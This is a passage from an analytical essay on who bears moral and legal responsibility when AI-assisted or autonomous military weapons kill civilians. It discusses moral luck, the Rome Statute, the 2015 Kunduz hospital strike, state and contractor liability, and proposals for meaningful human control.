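The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from whom Matthias takes his idea of control, discuss a similar example. A man on a beach sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. He seems responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save her, because he could not have saved her. If this is right, the ability to do otherwise matters more when we blame people for failing to prevent something than when we blame them for doing it. A supervisor on the loop is there to prevent harm, so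 Frankfurt's example is a poor guide to her responsibility even if it succeeds against premise 1 in general.

### Luck and agent-regret

Suppose two equally careless commanders control drones over the same slow link. One drone attacks an abandoned truck, and the other attacks a truck full of people. Most of us would blame the second commander more, although the difference between them was outside their control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this problem *moral luck*. If we should judge people only for what they control, both commanders deserve the same blame, but if outcomes also matter, luck can make one more blameworthy than the other.

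Philosophers still disagree about whether luck can make a careless act worse, but the supervisor was not careless, so her case does not depend on the answer. Two equally careful supervisors whose abort commands arrive too late are both blameless, regardless of who is in the truck.

Williams used the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Because he was driving, he will probably feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called *agent-regret*. Other people should try to comfort the driver, but they might think less of him if he felt no worse than a passer-by. As Gross explains, Williams thought that we cannot completely detach ourselves from the unintended results of our actions and still keep our sense of ourselves as agents.

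The supervisor's agent-regret could be fitting for the same reason, since she activated the drones. It would be a mistake to tell her that the deaths have nothing to do with her, or to treat her regret as an admission of guilt. The operator who took over after the launch is a harder case, because she did not cause the deaths. She might still regret that they happened while it was her job to prevent them, which gives her a closer connection to them than a bystander has.

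Agent-regret can lead people to make amends. Gross describes German soldiers who killed a woman and two children who had failed to stop at a checkpoint in Afghanistan in 2008. He treats the killings as excusable. The soldiers later petitioned successfully for a large payment to the families.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers argue that a person who is not responsible for a harm can become responsible by choosing to take responsibility for it. They can accept that nobody was at fault when the harm occurred but still reject premise 7, because someone may take responsibility for it later.

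David Enoch argues that morality can require us to take responsibility for things that are closely connected to us but outside our control, such as the accident in Williams's example. The driver is not to blame, but he should not just walk away, and he may have a duty to apologise or to help the family. On Enoch's account, the driver is not already responsible, but he does wrong if he refuses to take responsibility.

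Maximilian Kiener compares taking responsibility to giving consent, since both can change what people owe each other just through a declaration. He thinks someone can make herself *answerable* in this way for harm caused by AI, before or after it happens. He rejects an earlier proposal that commanders should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. That seems right, because agreeing to punishment doesn't make an innocent person guilty, although a volunteer can still promise to explain a death and make amends.

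Trystan Goetze argues that people who build computer systems are morally entangled through their work with what those systems do, somewhat as parents are entangled with their children's conduct. They should therefore take responsibility even when they were not at fault. Unlike Kiener's proposal, Goetze's does not depend on anyone volunteering, and it applies to designers whom tracing would excuse.

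All three proposals work better for people with some power. A commander can explain why he chose the weapon, stop using it and press for compensation. A design team can investigate the mistake and correct it. The supervisor can apologise and describe what happened, but she probably cannot pay the families or repair the link.

The operator also probably could not accept responsibility freely. Suppose the army asks every operator to sign a statement before each shift accepting responsibility for whatever the drones do. An operator who refuses may lose her post, and one who signs does not know what she will have to answer for. Signing would be about as voluntary as following an order. If taking responsibility resembles consent, pressure and ignorance should weaken it as they weaken consent.

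Enoch could reply that a duty doesn't need to be voluntary. That may justify asking the supervisor for a truthful account, and perhaps an expression of regret. But it does not justify asking her to accept the blame, especially if her commander would then avoid it. People could admire the German soldiers for their petition even if no one had a right to demand it.

### The supervisor, the commander and the designer

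The table applies these positions to the strike on the truck. The assumptions are that the supervisor pressed abort promptly, the commander knew about the slow link, the designer had disclosed the delay and tested the software thoroughly, and the software then made an unforeseeable mistake.

| Position | Premise it rejects | Supervisor | Commander | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | None | Not responsible | Not responsible for the software's mistake, but he did control the choice of link | Not responsible |
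| Sparrow, if the drones really choose their targets | None | Not one of his candidates | Unfair to hold him responsible for the drone's choice | Unfair to hold her responsible, since she was not negligent |
| Start button | 5 | Responsible only if pressing the button matters more than choosing the mission | Open to blame for the strike | Not responsible, since she did not start the mission |
| Tracing | 2 | No earlier fault | To blame for the failure to stop the attack | No earlier fault |
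| Joint responsibility | 7 | A small share or none | The largest share | A share if she knew, or should have known, the danger |
| Answerability | 1 | Should describe what she saw and did | Should justify using the drones | Should explain the tests |
| Taking responsibility | 7 | May volunteer, but nobody can demand that she take the blame | Should answer and make amends | Should do the same, according to Goetze |

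None of these positions gives a good reason to blame the supervisor. The start-button argument would give one only if we ignored who chose the mission. The commander is at fault on almost any view for relying on the slow link. Matthias and Sparrow can agree, because their arguments concern the machine's unpredictable behavior, not the commander's choice of equipment.

The main disagreement is about cases where everyone is careful. Suppose the link is fast, the supervisor has only one drone to watch, and the commander has good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than a human crew. The drone then mistakes the truck for a military vehicle and fires before anyone could have noticed. Tracing gives no grounds to blame anyone. Calderonio would still hold the commander open to blame, because the commander started the attack and knew the weapon could make mistakes. Königs could accept that nobody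 is to blame, and Kiener could ask the commander to make himself answerable anyway.

Sparrow would object that the people in the truck deserve more than this, but his remaining options are to blame a careful commander or to give up a weapon that kills fewer civilians than the alternative. If the weapon is safer, giving it up would lead to the deaths of other civilians, who also deserve respect. Premise 3 is therefore hard to defend as an absolute rule. It is more persuasive when an army has no good evidence that its weapon is safer, and then someone can be to blame for deciding to use it.

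## Whom can the law hold to account?

A good moral case for blaming a commander may still fail in court. To convict an operator or a commander of a war crime, a prosecutor must usually prove a guilty state of mind, and an honest mistake normally rules that out. A state can owe compensation even if nobody meant any harm, but victims can rarely find a court that can order it to pay. A manufacturer can often argue in its defence that it built what the military asked for, or that an officer made the final decision.

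| | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove | How AI makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She carried out a prohibited attack with the required intent and knowledge | She may sincerely have believed the software |
| Commander | His forces committed a crime that he failed to prevent or punish, or he committed one himself | A machine can't commit a crime, and the people using it may not have committed one either |
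| State | Its forces broke an international obligation | The state holds the data that would show what went wrong |
| Manufacturer | Its fault caused the harm, and no contractor defence applies | The software, the data and several people's decisions all contributed |

### What the operator knew

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or against a school or hospital that is not a military objective. The United States has not joined the treaty, but legal arguments about autonomous weapons often start from its definitions.

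Under Article 30, guilt normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) and negligence are lower standards. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a school:

| What she believed | State of mind | Guilty of intentionally attacking a school? |
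|---|---|---|
| It was a school, and she wanted to destroy it | Intent | Yes |
| It might well be a school, but she didn't check | Recklessness | Disputed |
| It was a barracks, though a quick search would have shown otherwise | Negligence | No |
| It was a barracks, and careful checks supported this | Reasonable mistake | No |

The second row is disputed because courts have differed. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites an International Criminal Court decision for the view that such crimes require direct intent. But when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it held that reckless attacks on civilians could also be criminal.

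Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if she therefore lacked the mental state the crime requires. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to believe that an absurd one was sincere. AI can make a mistake seem more sincere, because an officer who accepted a system's wrong label can cite it, and experiments on automation bias support her claim that people adopt such errors in good faith. The system's log may help the prosecutor if it shows that she opened a picture of children in a playground. A log showing only that she spent 20 seconds on the file is evidence of carelessness rather than knowledge.

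The drone supervisor is in a stronger position, since she tried to stop the attack. Bo expects prosecutions to focus increasingly on omissions, as machines do more of the work and people oversee them. Criminal law generally punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. The supervisor had the duty, but her abort command could not have arrived in time. The Rome Statute also has no general rule on omissions, so it is unclear when the International Criminal Court could convict even a supervisor who had a fast link and ignored what she saw.

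### When a system recommends and nobody orders

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Under Article 33, she can plead that she was obeying orders only if she was legally obliged to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. This defence would not cover an order to shoot prisoners, but it would probably cover an order to strike coordinates that a record describes as a barracks, even if the building is a school, because nothing in the order shows the mistake.

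An officer who approves a software recommendation can't plead that she was obeying an order, because a recommendation isn't one. In law she is free to reject it, so the decision to approve it is hers. This makes little difference if she honestly believed the recommendation, because she can still plead a mistake of fact. It matters more if she had doubts, because she took the risk herself and can't say, as a soldier who doubted an order could, that a superior had already decided.

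However, officers who approve targets are usually acting under orders. A commander may tell staff to use the system, to clear a certain number of targets per shift, or to treat anyone with a score of seven as an enemy. An officer should refuse an order to approve every target unseen, because it plainly conflicts with the duty to verify targets. An order to spend no more than 20 seconds on each target is harder to judge, because its lawfulness depends on how reliable the system is and what other people have already checked, and the officer may not know either. The duty to refuse was meant for obvious crimes, and it gives little guidance when the system makes an error that looks plausible.

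### Errors spread across people and machines

Bo's article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that war already has a gap in accountability. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he mistakenly believes it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks autonomous weapons would be a problem only if they widened this gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

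Bo answers that human and machine errors are hard to count separately. People choose and label the data that a system learns from, the system nominates a target, and an officer accepts it. Bo cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a *forced error*, in which a person's mistake directly causes a failure, but earlier problems in the system made that mistake inevitable. The Patriot director who fired an interceptor by ordering his launchers to "ready" came close to a forced error, because his superiors had left the system in automatic mode.

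This makes every part of a criminal case harder to prove:

- **The act.** A prosecutor must show who carried out the attack. Paola Gaeta, whom Bo cites, doubts that an attack caused by a failure of the AI always counts as the act of the user or commander.
- **The state of mind.** Bo expects the emphasis to shift from intent towards whether the user knew of, or could foresee, the risk of hitting civilians.
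- **Causation.** A programmer's choice may come years before a strike, with many other decisions in between. Courts often ask whether the result was foreseeable, but they may be unable to answer if nobody can explain the system's output.

A shift towards risk could help prosecutors convict a commander who ignored bad test results. It could also make misplaced responsibility worse, as Bo recognises, if courts convict operators for taking known risks that they had little power to reduce. A court that adopted the lower standard would therefore need to ask both who knew about the risk and who could have reduced it. This is speculative for now, since Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system as of 2025.

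Heller has a point that fewer mistakes would mean fewer victims, whether or not a court convicts anyone. But Bo is right that this is no reason to accept how the law treats the mistakes that remain. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. A planner may believe the commander pushed him into an unrealistic estimate of casualties, while the commander believes he relied on good information. If they used AI, both could also blame the system.

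### Is a machine a subordinate?

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior for crimes he did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that forces under a military commander's effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly. The commander must have known about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities.

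These elements are hard to prove even without AI. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

Article 28 requires a crime by someone else, and a drone can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge. That makes the provision hard to apply to the commander who gave the drone supervisor a slow link, even though its "should have known" standard seems to fit. Alessandra Spadaro makes this objection in the title of a 2023 article that Bo cites, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

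One reply is to treat the machine like a subordinate, because a commander gives it tasks and can restrain it. But the commander cannot punish a machine or report it to a prosecutor, and the Rome Statute forbids judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

Another reply is that the commander also has human subordinates. If an operator deliberately lets a drone attack civilians, the commander could be liable for her crime. But if she made an honest mistake, there is again no crime for him to answer for. An excuse that rightly protects the operator can therefore protect the commander too, even when he caused her mistake.

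It is more promising to charge the commander with carrying out the attack himself, using the drones as he might use artillery. The prosecutor then has to prove that he had the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. Suppose a weapon has a 1% chance of hitting civilians in each attack, the attacks are independent, and he orders 1,000 of them. The probability that it hits civilians at least once is

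1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

The commander can be almost certain that some attack will go wrong. If this were enough for guilt, nearly every commander of a large air campaign would be a war criminal. Courts look at particular attacks, and for each one he has good reason to expect that no civilians will die. He would be much easier to convict if he knew that the weapon could not distinguish civilians from soldiers at all, or that an attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to its military advantage.

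Commanders also have a duty of precaution. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must aim to minimise harm to civilians when choosing weapons and methods, and the attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined this treaty either, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

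This duty fits the drone commander better than Article 28 does, because he chose equipment that made an attack impossible to stop. The drones picked their own targets after he sent them out, so he had not verified the targets as carefully as an artillery officer should. That weakens the defence that artillery crews can't recall a shell either. AI can also make more precautions feasible. If software can compare a target record with recent satellite images in seconds, a commander who has it needs a stronger justification for relying on an old record.

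A failure to take precautions breaks the law of war, but it is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute. A prosecutor can use the failure as evidence of what the commander knew or was willing to risk, but must still prove the commander's state of mind.

### The Kunduz hospital

The American airstrike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 shows what can happen after a mistaken attack even when no AI is involved and investigators can question everyone who took part in the decision. The main source is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which the military published with redactions.

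An AC-130 gunship was supporting American special forces, whose Afghan partners planned to raid a different compound. The crew had taken off early without the usual briefing, and one of the aircraft's communications systems had failed. They had also moved away to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate. The coordinates they received led them to an empty field. They found the hospital about 300 metres away and asked whether it was the target.

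The commander on the ground could see neither building. He passed on Afghan soldiers' descriptions of the target through his air controller, but these also roughly matched the hospital. The controller called nine people in the compound hostile, in violation of the military's tactical guidance. At one point the crew's sensors found the correct compound, but the crew turned them back to the hospital. One crew member complained that the controller was vague, and the crew asked several times for clarification before firing.

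The aircrew watched the Kunduz hospital for 68 minutes, then fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes and 8 seconds. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016), also known as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), gives a higher figure of 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF raised its count after the investigation, and the American government did not independently verify the new figure.

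Hospital staff began calling American officials at 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes after the first shots, but the firing went on until 2:38. If the crew fired at a steady rate, about 134 of the 211 rounds came after the first call. According to the public summary, leaders were unaware of the strike until the crew had destroyed the hospital. The public summary omits a more damaging fact included in the classified one, that several levels of command knew before the last round hit that the crew was attacking the wrong compound. Both accounts can be true if the hospital was already in ruins when those commanders found out.

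The hospital had been on the military's No Strike List, a database of protected sites, for almost a year, but the crew did not have ready access to the list during the attack. As at Minab, the people who made the decision lacked information held elsewhere in the organisation that could have saved the building.

CENTCOM (2016) announced that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement but had not committed a war crime, because nobody knew they were firing on a hospital. It said the term "war crime" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". This follows the strict reading of the law. Under a recklessness standard, a prosecutor could have asked whether the ground commander knowingly took an unjustified risk by ordering fire on a building he could not see.

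The military identified 16 people for possible action. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, dealt with 12 of them and referred five who had returned to the United States to another general. One officer was in both groups. The figure of 12 that Devitt cites therefore leaves out four people whom other commanders punished. Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* that none of the 16 faced a court-martial, and an unnamed official quoted in the BBC's *Kunduz hospital bombing* said that nobody had filed criminal charges.

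A trial did not require a war crime, since American military law has offences, such as dereliction of duty, that require only negligence. The commanders chose administrative measures, such as reprimands, because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. Leniency on those grounds is defensible for an exhausted crew with poor equipment. But the investigators found "leadership failures at many levels", and the military hid the names of those involved, so outsiders can't check whether the punishments matched how much control each person had.

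Campbell also decided which of the investigators' findings to accept. The three generals who led the inquiry came from outside Afghanistan, but he was reviewing the conduct of his own command. He rejected most of their general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike and replaced their recommendations. One of the new recommendations addresses responsibility without agency by calling for each headquarters to accept the risks of what it approves, instead of "retaining the authority and delegating the risk to subordinate units".

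If software had matched the Afghan description to the hospital, investigators would also have needed its exact version, its settings and the data it used. Even then, they might not have been able to explain the match, whereas the crew could at least say why it had chosen the building.

### The state

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its obligations. The armed forces are part of the state, so what their members do in that role is generally attributable to it. A claimant does not usually have to prove that any individual meant to cause harm. A government could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming a drone that its own forces chose to launch.

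Proving that the attack broke an obligation is harder. A mistaken strike on a school may be lawful if its planners took every feasible precaution. To show that they did not, a claimant would need to know what warnings they had, how the system performed in tests and what other checks were available. The accused state usually holds all of this information, and much of it may be secret.

The claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Families who sue on their own face *sovereign immunity*, the rule that one state's courts generally can't judge another state for what that other state's armed forces do in war.

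A state may also be immune in its own courts. The United States allows people to sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not over the combatant activities of its military in wartime. In 1992 a federal appeals court applied this exception to reject claims by families of people killed on Flight 655.

Governments sometimes pay anyway. After Kunduz, the American military gave condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Such payments can help people quickly, but they are voluntary, and recipients don't get a ruling on what happened.

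Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, wants to replace this discretion with a duty. She argues that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap" because it offers nothing to civilians harmed by lawful attacks. Under her proposal for *war torts*, states would have to pay for harm to civilians from both lawful and unlawful acts of war. A state could owe compensation even if nobody had committed a war crime, just as a driver can owe it without having committed a crime.

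This would suit cases involving AI, because the people harmed in the truck would not have to show why the software mistook it for a military vehicle or what the supervisor was thinking. The state would also have less reason to look for an operator to blame, since it would owe the money either way. A faster system that made more mistakes would cost the state more, because it would have to pay for every wrongful strike.

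States would have to agree to war torts, and those that fight most often would have the most to lose. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. Families would still have to prove whose weapon hit them, which is difficult if several countries are bombing the same city and none admits the strike. War torts would work best as an addition to criminal law, because a state that pays compensation does not thereby hold its commander to account for sending out drones he could not recall.

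### The manufacturer

A person harmed by an ordinary product can sue its maker for a defective design, a missing warning or carelessness. American military contractors have an additional defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. *Boyle* protects a contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about the dangers involved.

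In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court limited how far this protection extends to contractors. A Taliban operative working for Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a suicide bomb on the base and killed five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised him properly. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued the company for negligence. A lower court held that such claims were barred because they arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

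The Supreme Court repeated an example from *Boyle* about an air-conditioning unit. If the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit, a maker can usually meet both the contract and a legal duty to include a safety feature. The same reasoning could apply to targeting software. If a contract requires software to rank 1,000 targets an hour but does not mention the age of the records behind them, a company could meet the contract and still add a warning about old records. The government contractor defence also generally does not cover stock products, which might include a commercial language model that the military buys unchanged. The defence would be stronger for software that the Pentagon had specified in detail.

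But Hencely was an American soldier suing over the supervision of an employee. A foreign family suing over a strike would face a harder case, because the justices accepted that claims may fail if the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own decision. If an officer approved the target, the manufacturer will say the decision was hers. Her approval, which makes her answerable within the military, could therefore protect the company in court. In 1992 the judges in the Flight 655 case also rejected the claims against the companies that built Aegis. *Hencely* weakens the idea that combat bars all such claims, but those families might still lose today.

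The dissenting justices feared that lawsuits would force the military to disclose sensitive documents and take service members away from their duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. These are real burdens, but the same disclosure might be a family's only chance to find out whether a company knew about a fault and kept quiet.

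### Commanders' duties and missing investigations

American officials say that existing law is enough. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes one who said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". They are right that a commander's duties do not lapse because he uses software, and a new law that moved responsibility to the machine would make things worse. But the statement does not divide responsibility between the operator and her superiors, so it leaves room to blame the operator alone.

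The duties also have little effect unless someone finds out what happened. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Nobody can judge that without knowing what the people who approved the strike saw and what they could have checked. In May 2026, the American commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals (The Intercept, 2026). If that was true, he had little way of knowing whether his forces were following the law.

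On the day he said this, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) published a review of the Pentagon's plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of 30 September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had hired specialists, issued new policies and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which a federal law requires. The review's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete at that point, while an appendix lists six and five. The Pentagon had fully met none of the objectives by the deadline.

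Some of the delays came from slow hiring and poor oversight before 2025. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply cutting the center. By April 2026 the Secretary had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had stopped. Its steering committee had not met since December 2024, many specialists had left or moved to other jobs, and the Army had ended funding for training in how to challenge mistaken target identifications.

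The Army had also stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm incidents, which was due to begin operating in October 2025. Without it, one command may not learn that another has already investigated the same kind of mistake. If a targeting system misidentified the same type of building in two regions, investigators could treat each case as an isolated human error.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes this as a finding of actual violations. According to The Intercept, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote in July that the Pentagon had impeded civilian protection "potentially in violation of federal law". The inspectors finished their fieldwork in September 2025, so the review can't show whether the cuts contributed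 to any particular strike in Iran.

The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was complying, because it had appointed the required official and the center still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan to meet the legal requirements. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to make sure the policy works, including through uniform procedures for investigating allegations, and left the recommendation open.

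Better investigations would not always lead to trials. At Kunduz, investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and had full access to classified information, and the commanders still chose reprimands. But the investigators established that the crew had the wrong building, that the hospital was on a list the crew could not readily consult, and that the crew's superiors had failed too. Without those facts, an inquiry could have stopped at the people who fired.

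## How could responsibility be matched to actual control?

An armed force can give its operators more control over decisions, or it can assign responsibility to the people who already have that control. More time and better information could help an officer who approves targets hours before a strike. They would do little for someone supervising a weapon that acts in seconds, so responsibility has to move to whoever chose that weapon and set its limits. Support for both approaches comes mostly from accident inquiries, simulations and argument, not from trials in military units.

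### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often ask for *meaningful human control*, a disputed standard under which people must control the use of force well enough to answer for it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that whether anyone can have such control over a very fast weapon depends on what "meaningful" and "control" mean.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition in 2018, with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible.

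The strike on the truck fails the tracking condition. The civilians in the back were a decisive reason to stop, and the supervisor recognised it, but the drone attacked anyway. The strike may still pass the tracing condition, because the commander understood the drones and knew about the slow link. A weapon can also pass tracking but fail tracing, if it avoids civilians in every test but nobody who uses it understands when it might fail.

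Neither condition requires anyone to watch the attack. A weapon with no supervisor could in principle satisfy both, while three drones with a supervisor and an abort button might not. The tracing condition also requires only one suitable person, so an inquiry could still blame the supervisor as well.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) consider a person's oversight of a system effective only if she has causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit her role. An exhausted operator may lack control over her actions, and an officer whose promotion depends on how many targets she approves may lack the right intentions. *Pseudo-choices*, such as the drone supervisor's abort button, give a person something to select but no way to prevent the harm. Sterz's paper also warns against these, according to Faas and colleagues, whose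 team includes Sterz.

### Checks on an operator's control

A commander could turn these conditions into checks that a unit must pass before it uses a system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has similar aims for civilian systems, but military systems need their own rules.

| Check | Failure it addresses | How to test it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | An officer has to approve a target before she can examine it | Compare the time reviewers need in exercises with the time the plan allows | More staff or fewer strikes |
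| Independent information | She cannot recognise a wrong recommendation | Insert false targets and count how many she finds | Analysts, translators and connected databases |
| Workload | Several weapons need her at once | Make them all err together | Fewer weapons per person |
| Abort function | The command arrives too late or has an unexpected effect | Use it repeatedly, including under jamming | Better links and more tests |
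| Protection for refusing | She has doubts but fears the consequences of saying no | Find out what happened to people who refused | Delays and some missed targets |

For the first check, if a team needs an hour to review each target, a plan to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours requires 1,000 / 24 ≈ 42 teams working around the clock. Leaders who have only 20 teams can strike fewer targets, start the review earlier or accept shorter checks. That decision belongs to the leaders, not the reviewers. But more time helps only if reviewers have something to examine. Participants in Holbrook's study had as long as they wanted for their first answers and still deferred to a robot that gave random answers.

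Software can supply some of the missing information if its designers make it look for reasons *not* to strike. In an earlier chapter, Devitt cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. It identified four ways in which AI could help:

- warn that civilians have moved into the area
- detect changes since staff estimated the likely harm to civilians
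- warn that the vehicle or building in view may not be the one that intelligence staff identified
- recognise protective symbols, such as a red cross.

Reviewers could also use such warnings to decide where to spend their time. If 100 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and software flags 60 of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, it produces 60 + 45 = 105 warnings. Spending an hour on each flagged target would take 105 hours, compared with 1,000 for the whole list. But 40 of the 895 unflagged targets would also be wrong, and reviewers might relax when they saw no flag. The software also needs a source other than the record it is checking, or it will repeat the record's mistakes.

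The evidence on workload comes mainly from civilian jobs. Devitt draws on an Australian workplace safety framework in which demanding jobs with little control increase strain, while control over the timing and order of tasks reduces it. Military plans for faster decisions would give operators less of that control. This is a good reason to worry about their health, but it doesn't show how many drones one person can safely supervise. Each unit would have to test its own crews with simultaneous alarms to find out.

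A single successful abort in a demonstration proves little. If an abort function failed in 10% of attempts, the chance of 30 successes in a row would still be about 4% (0.9³⁰). To rule out a 1% failure rate with similar confidence, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. They should also measure how long each abort takes, because one that takes 20 seconds is useless if the supervisor has 15. The Patriot units that relied on putting their launchers on standby learned in combat that an order to make the launchers ready could fire a missile. A better link also has a military drawback, since a drone that keeps sending video gives the enemy a signal to detect.

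Protecting people who refuse has the least direct evidence behind it. In the drone simulation, people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was probably because rejecting them all could not resolve the emergency. But an officer who rejects a target does prevent a strike, so she might refuse more often if it didn't put her career at risk. A commander could let her pause an attack without permission and explain afterwards, and promise not to punish an honest mistake. In missile defence, a wrong refusal can kill the people she is protecting, so this measure suits planned strikes better.

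### Asking operators where they lose control

A unit may formally pass these checks while its operators feel they have no real choice. Devitt proposes interviews that could reveal this, adapted from the *critical decision method*, an interview technique for studying how people make decisions at work. An operator would have to say precisely when she stopped feeling responsible, free to apply her own considerations, or capable of making the decision.

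The analyst who confirmed Christo as a target might answer that she felt capable until she reached a message in a dialect she didn't speak, and free until her three minutes were nearly over. She might have felt responsible only when she signed. A translator would restore her capability, but only a commander could extend the deadline. If she felt responsible after she had stopped feeling capable or free, the job may be exposing her to blame she does not deserve.

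Devitt recommends combining the interviews with existing measures of how well people understand their situation, because an operator can feel in control when she isn't. The method takes some of the operators' time and is most useful in exercises, when the army can still change the system. It is still a proposal, and Devitt gives no results from using it with military crews.

### When more control doesn't help

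Giving operators more options does not always improve their decisions. In the drone simulation, people whose support system left them one option decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. Those with two options did no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also ask whether the law should require human oversight at all if people improve the results only when they have no choice.

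This result partly reflects the design of the experiment, in which the single option was always correct until the last emergency. A real system will sometimes offer only a wrong option, and then it is valuable to have a person who can refuse it. But an army that gives operators a veto should measure whether they use it well.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can have meaningful control over AI weapons at all, because the speed and complexity of these systems shape how people working with them see and judge a situation. This is persuasive for a crew with seconds to respond, but less so for a strike on a building that has been on a target list for years, because an officer can step away from the screen and consult another source. Devitt accepts a related limit, that training can speed up the use of rules of thumb but cannot speed up careful deliberation in the same way.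 If people need to deliberate, they may have to do it before the weapon starts.

### Limits on area, duration and targets

A commander can decide in advance where a weapon may search, for how long and for which targets. Unlike an abort button, these limits can work when nobody can communicate with the weapon, if the weapon can keep to them. According to a legal argument that Devitt cites, commanders must limit the area and time in which a weapon operates in order to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. Where many civilians are present, commanders may also need further controls or live supervision.

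A simple estimate shows how much area and time matter:

expected wrongful attacks = area × time × civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × chance of misclassification

The supervisor's drones might search 10 square kilometres for three hours, with 20 civilian vehicles passing through each square kilometre every hour. If the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 for a military vehicle, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 10 × 3 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.6. If the commander limits the search to 2 square kilometres and half an hour, the expected number falls to 0.02, 30 times lower, although the software and the link are no better. The estimate assumes traffic is evenly spread, so it would be badly wrong if the smaller area contained a market.

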